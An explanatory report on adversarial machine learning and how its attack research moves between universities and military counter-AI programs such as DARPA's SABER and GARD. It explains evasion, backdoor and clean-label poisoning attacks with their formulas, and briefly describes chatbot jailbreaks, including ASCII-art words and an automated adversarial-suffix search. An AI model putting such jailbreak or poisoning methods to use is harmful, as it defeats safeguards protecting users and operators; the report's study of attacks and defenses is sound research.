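# How adversarial machine learning research passes between civilian science and military counter-AI

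## Attacks on machine learning and why armed forces study them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. A machine learning model learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. After training on many labeled photographs of trucks and tanks, for example, it can label a new photograph. Ordinary hacking exploits a mistake in a program, but an adversarial attack can succeed without one because it exploits the statistical relation between a model's training examples and its answers.

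Universities and technology companies have published a very large literature on these attacks, and armed forces have two reasons to read it. They are putting machine learning models into drones, ground vehicles and targeting systems, and want to know how an enemy could make those models fail. They also expect to meet enemy machines that use such models, and want to make those fail too.

### Four kinds of attack

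In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. Four of the attacks they define recur in military documents.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and deliberately alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have fooled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames, and road-sign classifiers with a few black and white stickers. A former CIA official gives a military example in The Cipher Brief, in which a pattern on an enemy's vehicles, perhaps one that no human would notice, makes a reconnaissance drone mistake them for civilian infrastructure. The enemy does not have to break into any computer to do this.

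Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker adds or alters examples so that the model learns the wrong lesson. Vassilev and colleagues note that even someone with little money could corrupt part of the public data on which developers train large models. Armies face a similar risk because they want to retrain models on data from the field. In 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, announced a program to attack American battlefield AI in realistic exercises. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of an intruder who gets into the store of retraining data and corrupts it so that a vehicle's vision model does badly in one particular environment but still does well on the test range.

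A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class and classified other images normally. A target detector with a backdoor might find every armored vehicle except those with a certain mark on the roof, and a buyer who did not know about the mark could test the detector for months without discovering the backdoor.

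Model extraction is an attempt to learn a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its design. An attacker can send the model many inputs and study its outputs, or steal the weights outright. An army would mostly use the extracted model to develop other attacks. For example, engineers who recover the weights from a captured drone can test camouflage on their own copy until they find a pattern that works.

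### How an adversarial example works

Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They hold the training examples fixed and adjust the weights. The author of an adversarial example does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input until the loss is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Let x be the input, for instance a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. Then:

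*choose the change d that maximizes the loss L(x + d, y), with every entry of d between −e and +e*

The number e is the attacker's budget. In a photograph, no pixel may change by more than e, and if e is small enough, a person sees the same picture as before.

A simple example shows how very small changes to an input can change a model's answer. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A score above zero means "vehicle" and a score below zero means "no vehicle". One picture scores +0.6. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the 1,000 changes together reduce it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the classifier's answer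 becomes "no vehicle".

Random noise of the same size would have little effect. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. The attack works because all thousand changes push the score in the same direction. It also works better with more inputs. Changes of the same size to only ten inputs would move the score by just 0.01, while an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs.

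In a deep neural network, an attacker uses the gradient to find which way to push each input, because the weights no longer show this directly. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each input changes, and the software that trains the network can compute it. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full budget in the direction the gradient indicates, as in the linear case. But because a deep network is not linear, the best direction shifts as the input moves. Mądry and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputed the gradient after each one, and pulled the input back whenever it left the permitted range. For several test images, they repeated this from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for each image were close together, which they took as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

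Researchers require the change to be small more for convenience than because real attackers are limited to small changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define adversarial examples simply as inputs designed to force a system into erroneous outputs. They point out that someone disguising a malicious program from a virus scanner can rewrite as much of it as they like, provided it still does its damage. Similarly, a tank crew can use a garish pattern on the hull as long as the detector misses the tank.

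### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute a gradient, so the first thing to settle about a published attack is often whether an attacker could plausibly have them. Researchers classify what the attacker has into access levels. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything, including the weights. With gray-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights, or data similar to what it trained on. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer of an online service can. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since recent methods typically find an adversarial example in under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

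Military planners add a fourth level, hidden-box access, in which the attacker cannot query the model at all. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists it alongside white-box, gray-box and black-box access for the SABER exercises. The NIST vocabulary has no separate name for it and counts it as black-box access. The distinction between hidden-box and black-box access matters more to an army than to a software company, because an army cannot query the model in an enemy's drone. It has to build the attack against another model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another.

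Rankings like this go back a decade, and so does military involvement in them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) ranked attackers from those who have both the training data and the network down to those who can only collect samples of its inputs and outputs. Five of the six authors were at universities and the sixth was at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their attack, which assumed knowledge of the network's weights, made a network that reads handwritten digits misread a digit as any other they chose. It succeeded 97% of the time and altered an average of about 4% of the pixels in each image.

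### From spam filters to chatbots

The first targets were spam filters. In 2004 two groups of researchers showed that senders could get past the linear classifiers then in use, and by 2006 others had poisoned a system that learned to recognize computer worms. The field stayed small until 2013, when two teams independently found that they could use gradients to construct adversarial examples efficiently. One team attacked deep networks that classify images, then the most admired systems in the field, and got a network to label a vehicle as an ostrich after changes that people could not see. Researchers introduced backdoor attacks in 2017. Since about 2023 much of the attention has gone to language models, which are usually attacked with text. A chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may answer it when the user draws the word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Vassilev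 and colleagues report more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

Military interest has not followed the recent shift toward language models. DARPA told bidders that language models were outside the scope of the SABER exercises, because the battlefield systems it expects soonest run small models that interpret images and other sensor data. The attacks relevant to these systems mostly date from the decade after 2013.

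Defenses have done worse than attacks throughout. A familiar sequence runs through the literature: a team proposes a defense and tests it against weak attacks, and another team breaks it with an attack designed for that defense in particular. One pair of researchers got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and a later group past thirteen defenses. Reviewing the record in March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues found three approaches to evasion that had held up:

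- Adversarial training puts adversarial examples, with their correct labels, into the training data. It is expensive, and the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Randomized smoothing asks the model about many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for some inputs and only against changes up to a certain size.
- Formal verification proves that no change within the budget can alter the answer. It has trouble with large networks.

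They conclude that building models that resist evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem". In an early result from Mądry and colleagues, their best adversarially trained network for a standard set of small color photographs was right 46% of the time under the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and 64% of the time when the attacker had no direct access to it. Defending against poisoning is no easier. Researchers have proved an impossibility result for one class of poisoning attacks, and most defenses against backdoors assume that the model classifies images and that the trigger always looks the same.

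### Counter-AI

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for civilian scientists to study these attacks even when no enemy is involved. The attacks help measure how far a model still is from human perception, and they find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search for the worst case is far more likely to find it. The same researchers doubt that many real attackers would bother to fool a self-driving car, since there is little money in it. That doubt does not apply in war, where the other side has strong reasons to try.

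Counter-AI is the military name for work on defeating an opponent's AI systems and protecting one's own. China's People's Liberation Army has written about both. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), its doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" targets the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Units learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed poisoned data to an opponent. For protection, commanders practice recognizing when their own systems' recommendations are bad and overruling them. In one exercise, the defending side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The attackers' AI-assisted targeting fired on them, which gave away the attackers' positions, and the attackers lost more than half of their firing units. Decoys also fool human gunners, so the exercise is weak evidence that anybody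 has used adversarial examples in the strict sense, but it does show how easily counter-AI can overlap with older kinds of deception.

The two halves also share their tools. SABER exists to find weaknesses in American AI systems using an AI red team, a group authorized to attack them. But DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope" and that the program was not interested in defense. An adversarial patch that stops an American vehicle in an exercise could also stop another country's vehicle, if it works on that vehicle's AI model.

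Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as commanders come to depend on it. Her study, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, produced by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists threats including stolen weights, poisoned training data, spoofed sensors and physical damage to data centers. The argument is persuasive for theft and sabotage but fits evasion less well, because the attacker doesn't break into anything and the model's owner has no intrusion to detect.

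Money, methods, software, people and findings can all pass between this military work and civilian science. A defense agency can pay a university to study attacks, and its own testers can use published methods and the free software that carries them out. Researchers can move into military work for a contract or a career, and may publish what they learn there if the sponsor allows it. Some of this exchange is easy to see. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* is a presentation to possible bidders by the army officer in charge of the program (Bastian, 2025). The first research paper it cites is the 2017 academic paper on stickers and road signs.

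## Defense funding of open research on attacks

University groups produce much of the published research on attacking machine learning, and they need outside money to pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and computers. In the United States some of that money comes from the armed forces, through the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The Army and the Air Force also run laboratories that sign research agreements with universities. DARPA funds programs that last a few years and have a stated goal, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.

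Usually, a defense office publishes a call for proposals, a professor applies, and the university receives a numbered award. When the research group publishes its results, it names the sponsor and award number in the acknowledgments. Outsiders can therefore trace a publicly available attack back to the defense office that helped fund it.

### From award to paper

The Army Research Laboratory was the only sponsor of the 2015 attack on a digit-reading network by Papernot and colleagues. It funded the work through a cooperative agreement for its Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance. Under a cooperative agreement, an agency's own scientists take part in the research, whereas under a grant the agency mostly pays and waits for results. One of the paper's six authors was an Army scientist. According to the acknowledgment, the authors' views are not official Army policy, and the government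 may copy and distribute the paper for its own purposes regardless of copyright. The researchers also studied defense. When they added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data, the success rate of their attack fell by 7.2% and the average size of the changes it needed grew by 37.5%.

The award number, W911NF-13-2-0045, gives a rough date for the funding. W911NF is the code for the Army office that signed the award, 13 stands for fiscal year 2013, and 2 means a cooperative agreement (a 1 would mean a grant). The Army therefore signed it by September 2013, two years before the paper appeared. At that time, researchers had barely begun to use gradients to attack neural networks.

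Defense money has also funded research on both attacks and defenses. In 2015 four of the same six authors, including the Army scientist, helped propose a defense called defensive distillation. A classifier's last layer turns raw scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a number called the temperature softens those probabilities. The researchers trained a network at a temperature of 100 and then ran it at a temperature of 1. The training made the raw scores far larger; in one later measurement, their total size averaged 482 instead of 5.8. At a temperature of 1, scores that large give the chosen answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds all the others to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. In the original tests on handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0.5%.

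In 2016 two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, broke the defense by working with the raw scores, where the gradient was still usable. They succeeded every time under each of three common measures of the size of the change. They also broke it through transferability, by finding images that an undefended network misread with great confidence. Once that confidence was high enough, the same images fooled the defended network too. The researchers thanked Papernot for discussing how to rebuild the defense. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund this work, and an Army scientist had helped to design the defense. The other sponsors were three technology companies and the Hewlett Foundation, a private charity.

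The Air Force award dates from fiscal year 2012, before the first gradient attacks on neural networks. The gap between award and paper was even longer for a well-known attack on language models, an automated jailbreak published in 2023. The program searches for a string of text that makes a chatbot comply when a user adds it to a forbidden request. The researchers found these strings using the weights of open models, and some also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see. One of their awards, from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, dates from fiscal year 2015, years before chatbots of this kind existed. Another, from the Army Research Office, dates from fiscal year 2021.

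These dates make it unlikely that a military official ordered any of the three attacks. Agencies can renew an award and add tasks under the original award number, so an official may have encouraged the work later. But the funding looks more like general support for capable research groups.

### Poison Frogs and the SABER notice

In one case, a defense agency helped fund research on an attack and later cited the attack as a reason for a military program. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) describes the attack, which uses correctly labeled pictures. Most earlier poisoning attacks on neural networks needed wrong labels in the training data, which a careful human checker could catch. An attacker could post the correctly labeled pictures online and wait for a developer's software to collect them, without breaking into anything.

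The attacker picks a target, for example a photograph of a fish that the model should later mistake for a dog, and a base, an ordinary photograph of a dog. Let t be the target, b the base, and f(x) the list of numbers that the network's next-to-last layer produces for a picture x. Then:

*choose the picture x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²*

The first term measures how differently the network represents x and the fish, and the second measures how much x and the dog differ pixel by pixel. β sets the balance between them. A person sees a dog in the resulting picture and labels it "dog", but inside the network it is close to the fish. When the developer retrains the model, the boundary between the two classes shifts to put this picture on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too, without the attacker altering the fish photograph.

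Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on a common shortcut, in which a developer takes a finished public network and retrains only its last layer. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, a single poisoned picture was enough every time. A comparable method from 2017 had succeeded 57% of the time. The model's accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so the developer would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The perfect score depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which let it fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also had to know the weights of the public network, though not the rest of the training data.

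The attack was much harder when the developer retrained every layer. The network's early layers then changed to separate the poisoned picture from the target, and a single poisoned picture had no effect. The researchers got around this by using about 50 poisoned pictures and blending a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. This worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisoned pictures were dogs. In another test, with airplanes as targets and frogs as the poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the 50 airplanes that the network classified with least confidence, and 53% of the time against airplanes chosen at random.

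The paper's acknowledgments list its sponsors by author. Two authors credited the Office of Naval Research, two DARPA awards and the Sloan Foundation, a private charity. One DARPA award came from Lifelong Learning Machines, a program on systems that keep learning while in use, and the other was an award for young professors. A third author credited the chip company Xilinx and the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American university science outside medicine. Two more credited "the Department of Defense" without naming an office or award, and the remaining two listed no sponsor.

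In January 2025, DARPA announced SABER. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), a notice to possible bidders, cites four research papers, each as an example of a different kind of attack. Poison Frogs is the example of data poisoning.

For manipulated inputs, DARPA cited *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a paper by three Google researchers that lists no sponsor. It introduced the fast gradient sign method and attributed adversarial examples to the almost linear behavior of networks. It explained transferability, the tendency of examples built against one model to fool another, in the same way: if two models learn similar weights from the same task, a push in one direction should fool both. The researchers tested two simpler models on adversarial examples built against a deep network. When both the deep network and the simpler model were wrong,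 a linear model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a strongly nonlinear model. The result matters to an army that has to rely on transferability.

The example of a physical patch is *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021). Earlier patches carried computed patterns that a printer could distort and a bystander might notice. Wei and colleagues used ordinary cartoon stickers and computed only where on a face to put them and at what angle. Their program queried the face recognition system with a set of candidate placements, kept those that most reduced its confidence in the right name, and tried new placements near them, using roughly 400 to 600 queries per face. In a physical test, a sticker fooled the system in up to 98.46% of the video frames as the wearer's head moved. A commercial face recognition service was harder to fool, and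 in digital tests the best sticker hid a person's identity from it 46% of the time. When the researchers put stickers on real traffic signs, a detector read a 100 km/h speed limit as 40 or 30. They thanked Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

For model stealing, DARPA cited *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Hong Kong Baptist University and the University of Sydney. The choice is odd because model stealing is another name for model extraction, whereas model inversion uses a model to reconstruct the private data it learned from, such as the face of a person in the training set. A typical inversion attack searches the outputs of a realistic face generator for one that the target model confidently labels with the victim's name. The survey's 2026 revision treats model stealing as a separate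 attack and gives it only a short entry. DARPA may have wanted one recent reference for each kind of threat.

Poison Frogs is the only one of the four papers that acknowledges American defense funding. The paper links the two DARPA programs, but this is weak evidence that the funding shaped SABER. DARPA cited the paper in the notice only to show that poisoning is possible, and other papers could have shown the same. However, DARPA also wanted contractors to survey, select and develop attack techniques for the exercises, so published methods like this one were candidates for use.

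### Who paid for nine papers

The table covers the papers above and two earlier landmarks: the multi-step attack by Mądry and colleagues, and a 2020 study that broke thirteen published defenses.

| Attack or subject | Year | Sponsors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 2014 | None |
| Attack on a digit reader (Papernot and colleagues) | 2015 | Army Research Laboratory |
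| Attack that broke defensive distillation | 2016 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Hewlett Foundation |
| Multi-step gradient attack and adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2017 | National Science Foundation, Google, Sloan Foundation |
| Poisoning with correct labels (Shafahi and colleagues) | 2018 | Office of Naval Research, DARPA, "Department of Defense", Sloan Foundation, Xilinx, National Science Foundation |
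| Attacks on thirteen defenses | 2020 | IARPA and DARPA, among others |
| Real stickers on faces and road signs (Wei and colleagues) | 2021 | Huawei, National Natural Science Foundation of China |
| Automated jailbreak of language models | 2023 | DARPA, Air Force Research Laboratory, Army Research Office, National Science Foundation |
| Survey of model inversion (Zhou and colleagues) | 2024 | None |

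Five of the nine papers had American defense or intelligence funding. Four of those five also credited other sponsors, and a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, provided computing for the jailbreak paper. Only the 2015 paper relied on a single military sponsor. The table doesn't show how common defense funding is across the field, because most of these papers were chosen for their fame and the rest because DARPA cited them.

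The clearest counterexample is the work of Mądry and colleagues, who credited only civilian sponsors for one of the field's most influential papers.

### What acknowledgments leave out

Acknowledgments do not show whether research would have happened without its funders. Many individual attacks probably would have been developed anyway. Researchers at Google produced a major result without an outside sponsor, two teams independently found gradient attacks in 2013, and a weaker version of the Poison Frogs attack existed before Shafahi and colleagues began to improve on it. With so many groups working on similar problems, losing one grant might have delayed a particular attack by months. Defense money may matter more for the supply of researchers. University awards mostly pay for students and junior researchers, who can go on to work on attacks for the rest of their careers, and a single paper's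 acknowledgments do not record this long-term effect.

A funding acknowledgment in a paper doesn't show whether the sponsor used the results. The agency's later work is better evidence. DARPA, for example, went on to run Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program on defenses against deception that also produced software for testing those defenses.

Most acknowledgments also leave out the amounts. A reader of the 2016 paper cannot tell whether the Air Force paid for most of the work or a small part. The names of sponsors can be vague too. Two Poison Frogs authors credited only "the Department of Defense". A paper that lists no sponsor still had funding. Google paid its own researchers, and universities pay professors' salaries out of their general budgets.

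These gaps make it hard to count defense funding across the field. A program that searched acknowledgments for the prefixes of military award numbers, such as W911NF for the Army or N00014 for the Navy, would find the Navy award in Poison Frogs. It would miss the vague entry in the same paper and one of the two DARPA awards, D18AP00055, which has a different prefix because an Interior Department office handles some of DARPA's paperwork and uses its own numbers.

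Acknowledgment habits also differ between fields. According to the literature review in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016), about 6% to 35% of articles in several information science journals acknowledged funding, compared with 94% in the biology journal *Cell*. The gap partly reflects how much money the research needs and partly how authors and journals behave. The review found that rates also vary by funder and country. Counting acknowledgments would therefore probably understate defense funding where authors rarely mention sponsors, and comparing countries this way could mislead even more.

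### China and Britain

The sticker attack shows how a list of sponsors can mislead about Chinese research. Both of its sponsors are nominally civilian, but all three authors worked at Beihang University in Beijing, one of seven Chinese universities with such close ties to the defense industry that analysts call them the "Seven Sons of National Defence". A reader could class the paper as civilian from its sponsors or as military from its university, but neither label would establish whether the People's Liberation Army has any interest in sticker attacks. Poison Frogs is also hard to classify, because its authors worked at two civilian universities with partly military funding.

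For a study of Chinese military research, knowing who employs a paper's authors is therefore at least as useful as knowing who sponsored the work. It is still only a starting point, because a university with military ties also teaches ordinary engineering and does work for companies, and Huawei had its own commercial reasons to care about the security of face recognition.

In November 2024 the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with an initial £8.22 million of public money. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Its university researchers have direct contact with the agencies most likely to use their results, much as Papernot and colleagues did when they wrote their paper with an Army scientist.

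## How open methods become military test software

DARPA published the call for proposals for GARD, its program on defending AI against deception, and the teams it funded published papers and code. Outsiders can therefore trace how methods from open research reached military testers.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, starts from the arms race between attacks and defenses. DARPA wanted defenses that would hold against broad categories of attack and would not fund research aimed only at one specific attack.

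DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. In the first, several teams would study why models are vulnerable and build defenses. In the second, a single team would build a testbed, software that runs attacks on a model under fixed conditions and measures how far its accuracy drops. No organization could win awards in both areas, because DARPA did not want a team evaluating its own defense.

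All performers working on defenses had to protect models for still images, plus models for sound, video or both. The simulated attackers would have white-box, black-box or hidden-box access (DARPA then called hidden-box attacks "blind").

DARPA's GARD program would "rely exclusively on published attacks", so the teams it funded were not to invent new ones, and the testbed team had to add attacks from the literature as they appeared. DARPA also excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets. The testbed therefore contained attacks developed by researchers who often had no connection to DARPA, and it ran on civilian images and recordings. Military testers would later have to adapt it to their own models.

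### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA's scores compare four accuracy figures for the same task:

- N is the accuracy of the ordinary model when nobody attacks it.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defense, the baseline.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

From these come two scores:

*DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)*

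*DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)*

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a new defense recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the new defense's gain in accuracy divided by the baseline defense's gain. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and the new defense raises it to 50%. The new defense recovers 40 of the 80 lost percentage points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline recovers 20, so the DIBD is 2.

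Civilian sponsors paid for the adversarial training work of Mądry and colleagues. Two years later, DARPA named it as an example of a baseline for a defense program.

The program was to last 48 months, with harder tests and higher targets in each phase.

| Phase | Length | Main addition to the tests | Target for images (DFOM / DIBD) | Target for sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
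| 1 | 12 months | One sensor at a time | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors, backdoors | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Mixed kinds of sensor, defenses that adapt | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

The sound and video targets for the last phase look strange. A defense can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so DIBD can exceed 100 only if the baseline recovers less than a hundredth of the loss, or less than 0.8 of the 80 points in the example above. DARPA noted in the call that researchers had done far less work on sound than on images, and it may have expected existing defenses to be almost useless for sound.

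Both scores also depend on the strength of the attacks in the testbed, since a weak attack makes any defense look good. DARPA warned performers that a team could game a simpler measure, N − M, by using weak attacks.

### Results from the testbed

Two groups with GARD funding, one at a university and one at a chip company, published detailed results from the program's tests.

In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Joshi, Villalba and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University worked on a task from GARD's evaluation, in which a model identifies which of 40 people is speaking in a recording. They used 1,283 test recordings and scaled the sound wave to run from −1 to 1. Without an attack, their undefended model identified every speaker correctly. The fast gradient sign method, with changes of at most 0.01, reduced its accuracy to 89%. An attack that took many small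 steps within the same limit reduced it to 0%. An attack that they built against a very different model and then transferred to this one had no effect.

Joshi and colleagues then tried defenses that clean up a recording before the model processes it, and gave the attacker knowledge of each one. The best defense added random noise and used a second network to regenerate the speech. It raised average accuracy across the attacks from 52% to 93%.

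The same study tested a simpler defense, in which the researchers added noise to every recording and retrained the model to cope with it. Under the many-step attack with changes up to 0.01, this model was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the study's baseline, the best of its adversarially trained models. Under GARD's formulas, these figures give a DFOM of about 0.98, which beats the final-phase target, and a DIBD of about 2.5, which misses even the middle-phase target of 10. No defense could have reached 10 on this test, because a perfect one would have scored only 2.54. When the researchers allowed changes ten times larger, which a listener would easily hear, accuracy with the noise defense fell to 18.9%.

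*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Intel, used the program's materials to study an attack. Printers and cameras distort a picture in ways that are hard to express as a formula, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient through them. Xu and colleagues measured the loss on the distorted picture, then calculated the gradient as if the distortion did not exist. This works because a pixel that is brighter in the file is also brighter in the photograph. The resulting gradient has the wrong size, but common attacks use only its direction, which is right. Other researchers had already used this trick to break many defenses.

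The Intel team recreated 20 street scenes from GARD's seventh evaluation in CARLA, a free driving simulator, and attacked a detector of vehicles and pedestrians that comes with the testbed. GARD's evaluation had used adversarial patches pasted onto finished images, but Xu and colleagues had the simulator draw each patch as part of the scene, so that lighting, weather and nearby objects affected how it looked. They scored the detector by average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

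With a harmless painting in the patch area, the detector scored 43.29%. An attack using the testbed's example settings, which ignored the distortion, reduced the score only to 38.73%. Adding the gradient trick to the same attack reduced the score to 0%. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, so that the painting looked untouched, the score still fell to 4.22%. A tester who had run only the first attack would have judged the detector fairly safe.

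The team also tested printed photographs, but only six. A standard image classifier correctly identified five from phone photos of ordinary printouts, but none after changes of at most 4 brightness steps.

Xu and colleagues called their attack novel, although DARPA had told GARD's performers not to develop new ones. The team may still have stayed within the program's terms, because the gradient trick was already public and DARPA had allowed for renegotiating the work if published attacks proved insufficient. Even so, the case suggests that a program meant to develop defenses can also fund better attacks.

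### From the Toolbox to HEART

Many of the attacks in GARD's testbed come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free collection of attacks and defenses. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defense modules in ART. According to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*, IBM started ART in 2018, before GARD existed. IBM moved it to the Linux Foundation in July 2020, and GARD's research teams later added datasets and evaluation methods.

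Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, built the testbed, called Armory. Most of Armory's attacks come from the Toolbox. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, supplied datasets and test scenarios. Joshi and colleagues used Armory to set up the speaker task and the Toolbox to generate the attacks.

DARPA released the collection to the public in December 2021. Program manager Bruce Draper compared the decision to cryptography, where researchers improve their systems by letting everyone try to break them. The release also included Google's "test dummies," defenses with known flaws on which researchers can practice finding mistakes (DARPA, 2021).

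The release also included a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places, first published in *APRICOT* (2019). The patches make object detectors report things that are not there. For *Segment and Complete* (2021), a study of a defense against patches, three annotators marked the exact outline of the patch in the set's 1,011 photographs, and these outlines are also available.

By March 2024 DARPA had handed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Defense Department had set up in 2022 to spread AI through the armed forces. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, announced the handover publicly and said the office could customize the open tools for military needs, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The Pentagon had requested $10 million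 for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending.

Work on the military version had started before Turek spoke. In 2023 Two Six Technologies copied Armory for a CDAO program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing military AI. According to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*, the copy stayed on a closed server because the CDAO had not yet decided how JATIC should treat open-source code, and it changed until it had little in common with the original. The company then planned to publish it as Armory's next release by the end of 2023.

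Under that plan, the public copy would be the authoritative one. JATIC's server would automatically fetch updates from it, including error reports and changes proposed by the public. Only the company's staff could approve changes. JATIC's internal planning notes would stay on the closed server, so outsiders could help improve the tool without seeing how the military planned to use it.

Two Six Technologies now distributes the result as Armory-library and credits two contracts for it, one from DARPA and one from the Army for JATIC. The contract numbers date from fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023.

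IBM similarly made a military version of the Toolbox, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), by selecting parts of it for Defense Department testers. HEART includes both white-box and black-box attacks, and covers attacks that an enemy could carry out physically as well as digital ones. According to IBM's *Introduction to HEART*, the company added compatibility with JATIC's other tools, records for checking the quality of a test, and an interface for people who write little code. IBM's presentation *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* lists drones and surveillance as the intended uses.

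The military features in these descriptions mostly add convenience and compatibility, and the attacks are the ones already in the Toolbox. HEART is also free to download, so another country's engineers can use it to test their own models or to develop attacks on American ones.

### Who maintains and uses the tools in 2026

The Toolbox still belongs to the Linux Foundation, and IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says that IBM's team leads its development. The latest release listed on pepy.tech's download-count page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, dates from July 2025. The page shows about 1.9 million downloads in total and 27,716 in a recent 30-day period. Those figures include downloads by automated systems, so the number of users is certainly much smaller. Two Six Technologies has stopped developing the original Armory in favor of Armory-library, and IBM publishes HEART.

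JATIC is funded from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* lists the intended users as Defense Department programs, research laboratories, companies and universities. Actual users are harder to find. IBM's tutorial for defense users, for example, follows a character called Amelia who learns about HEART from JATIC's website. None of these documents names a drone, vehicle or targeting system whose developers ran the tests, so it is unclear whether the software has changed any decision to buy or field a system.

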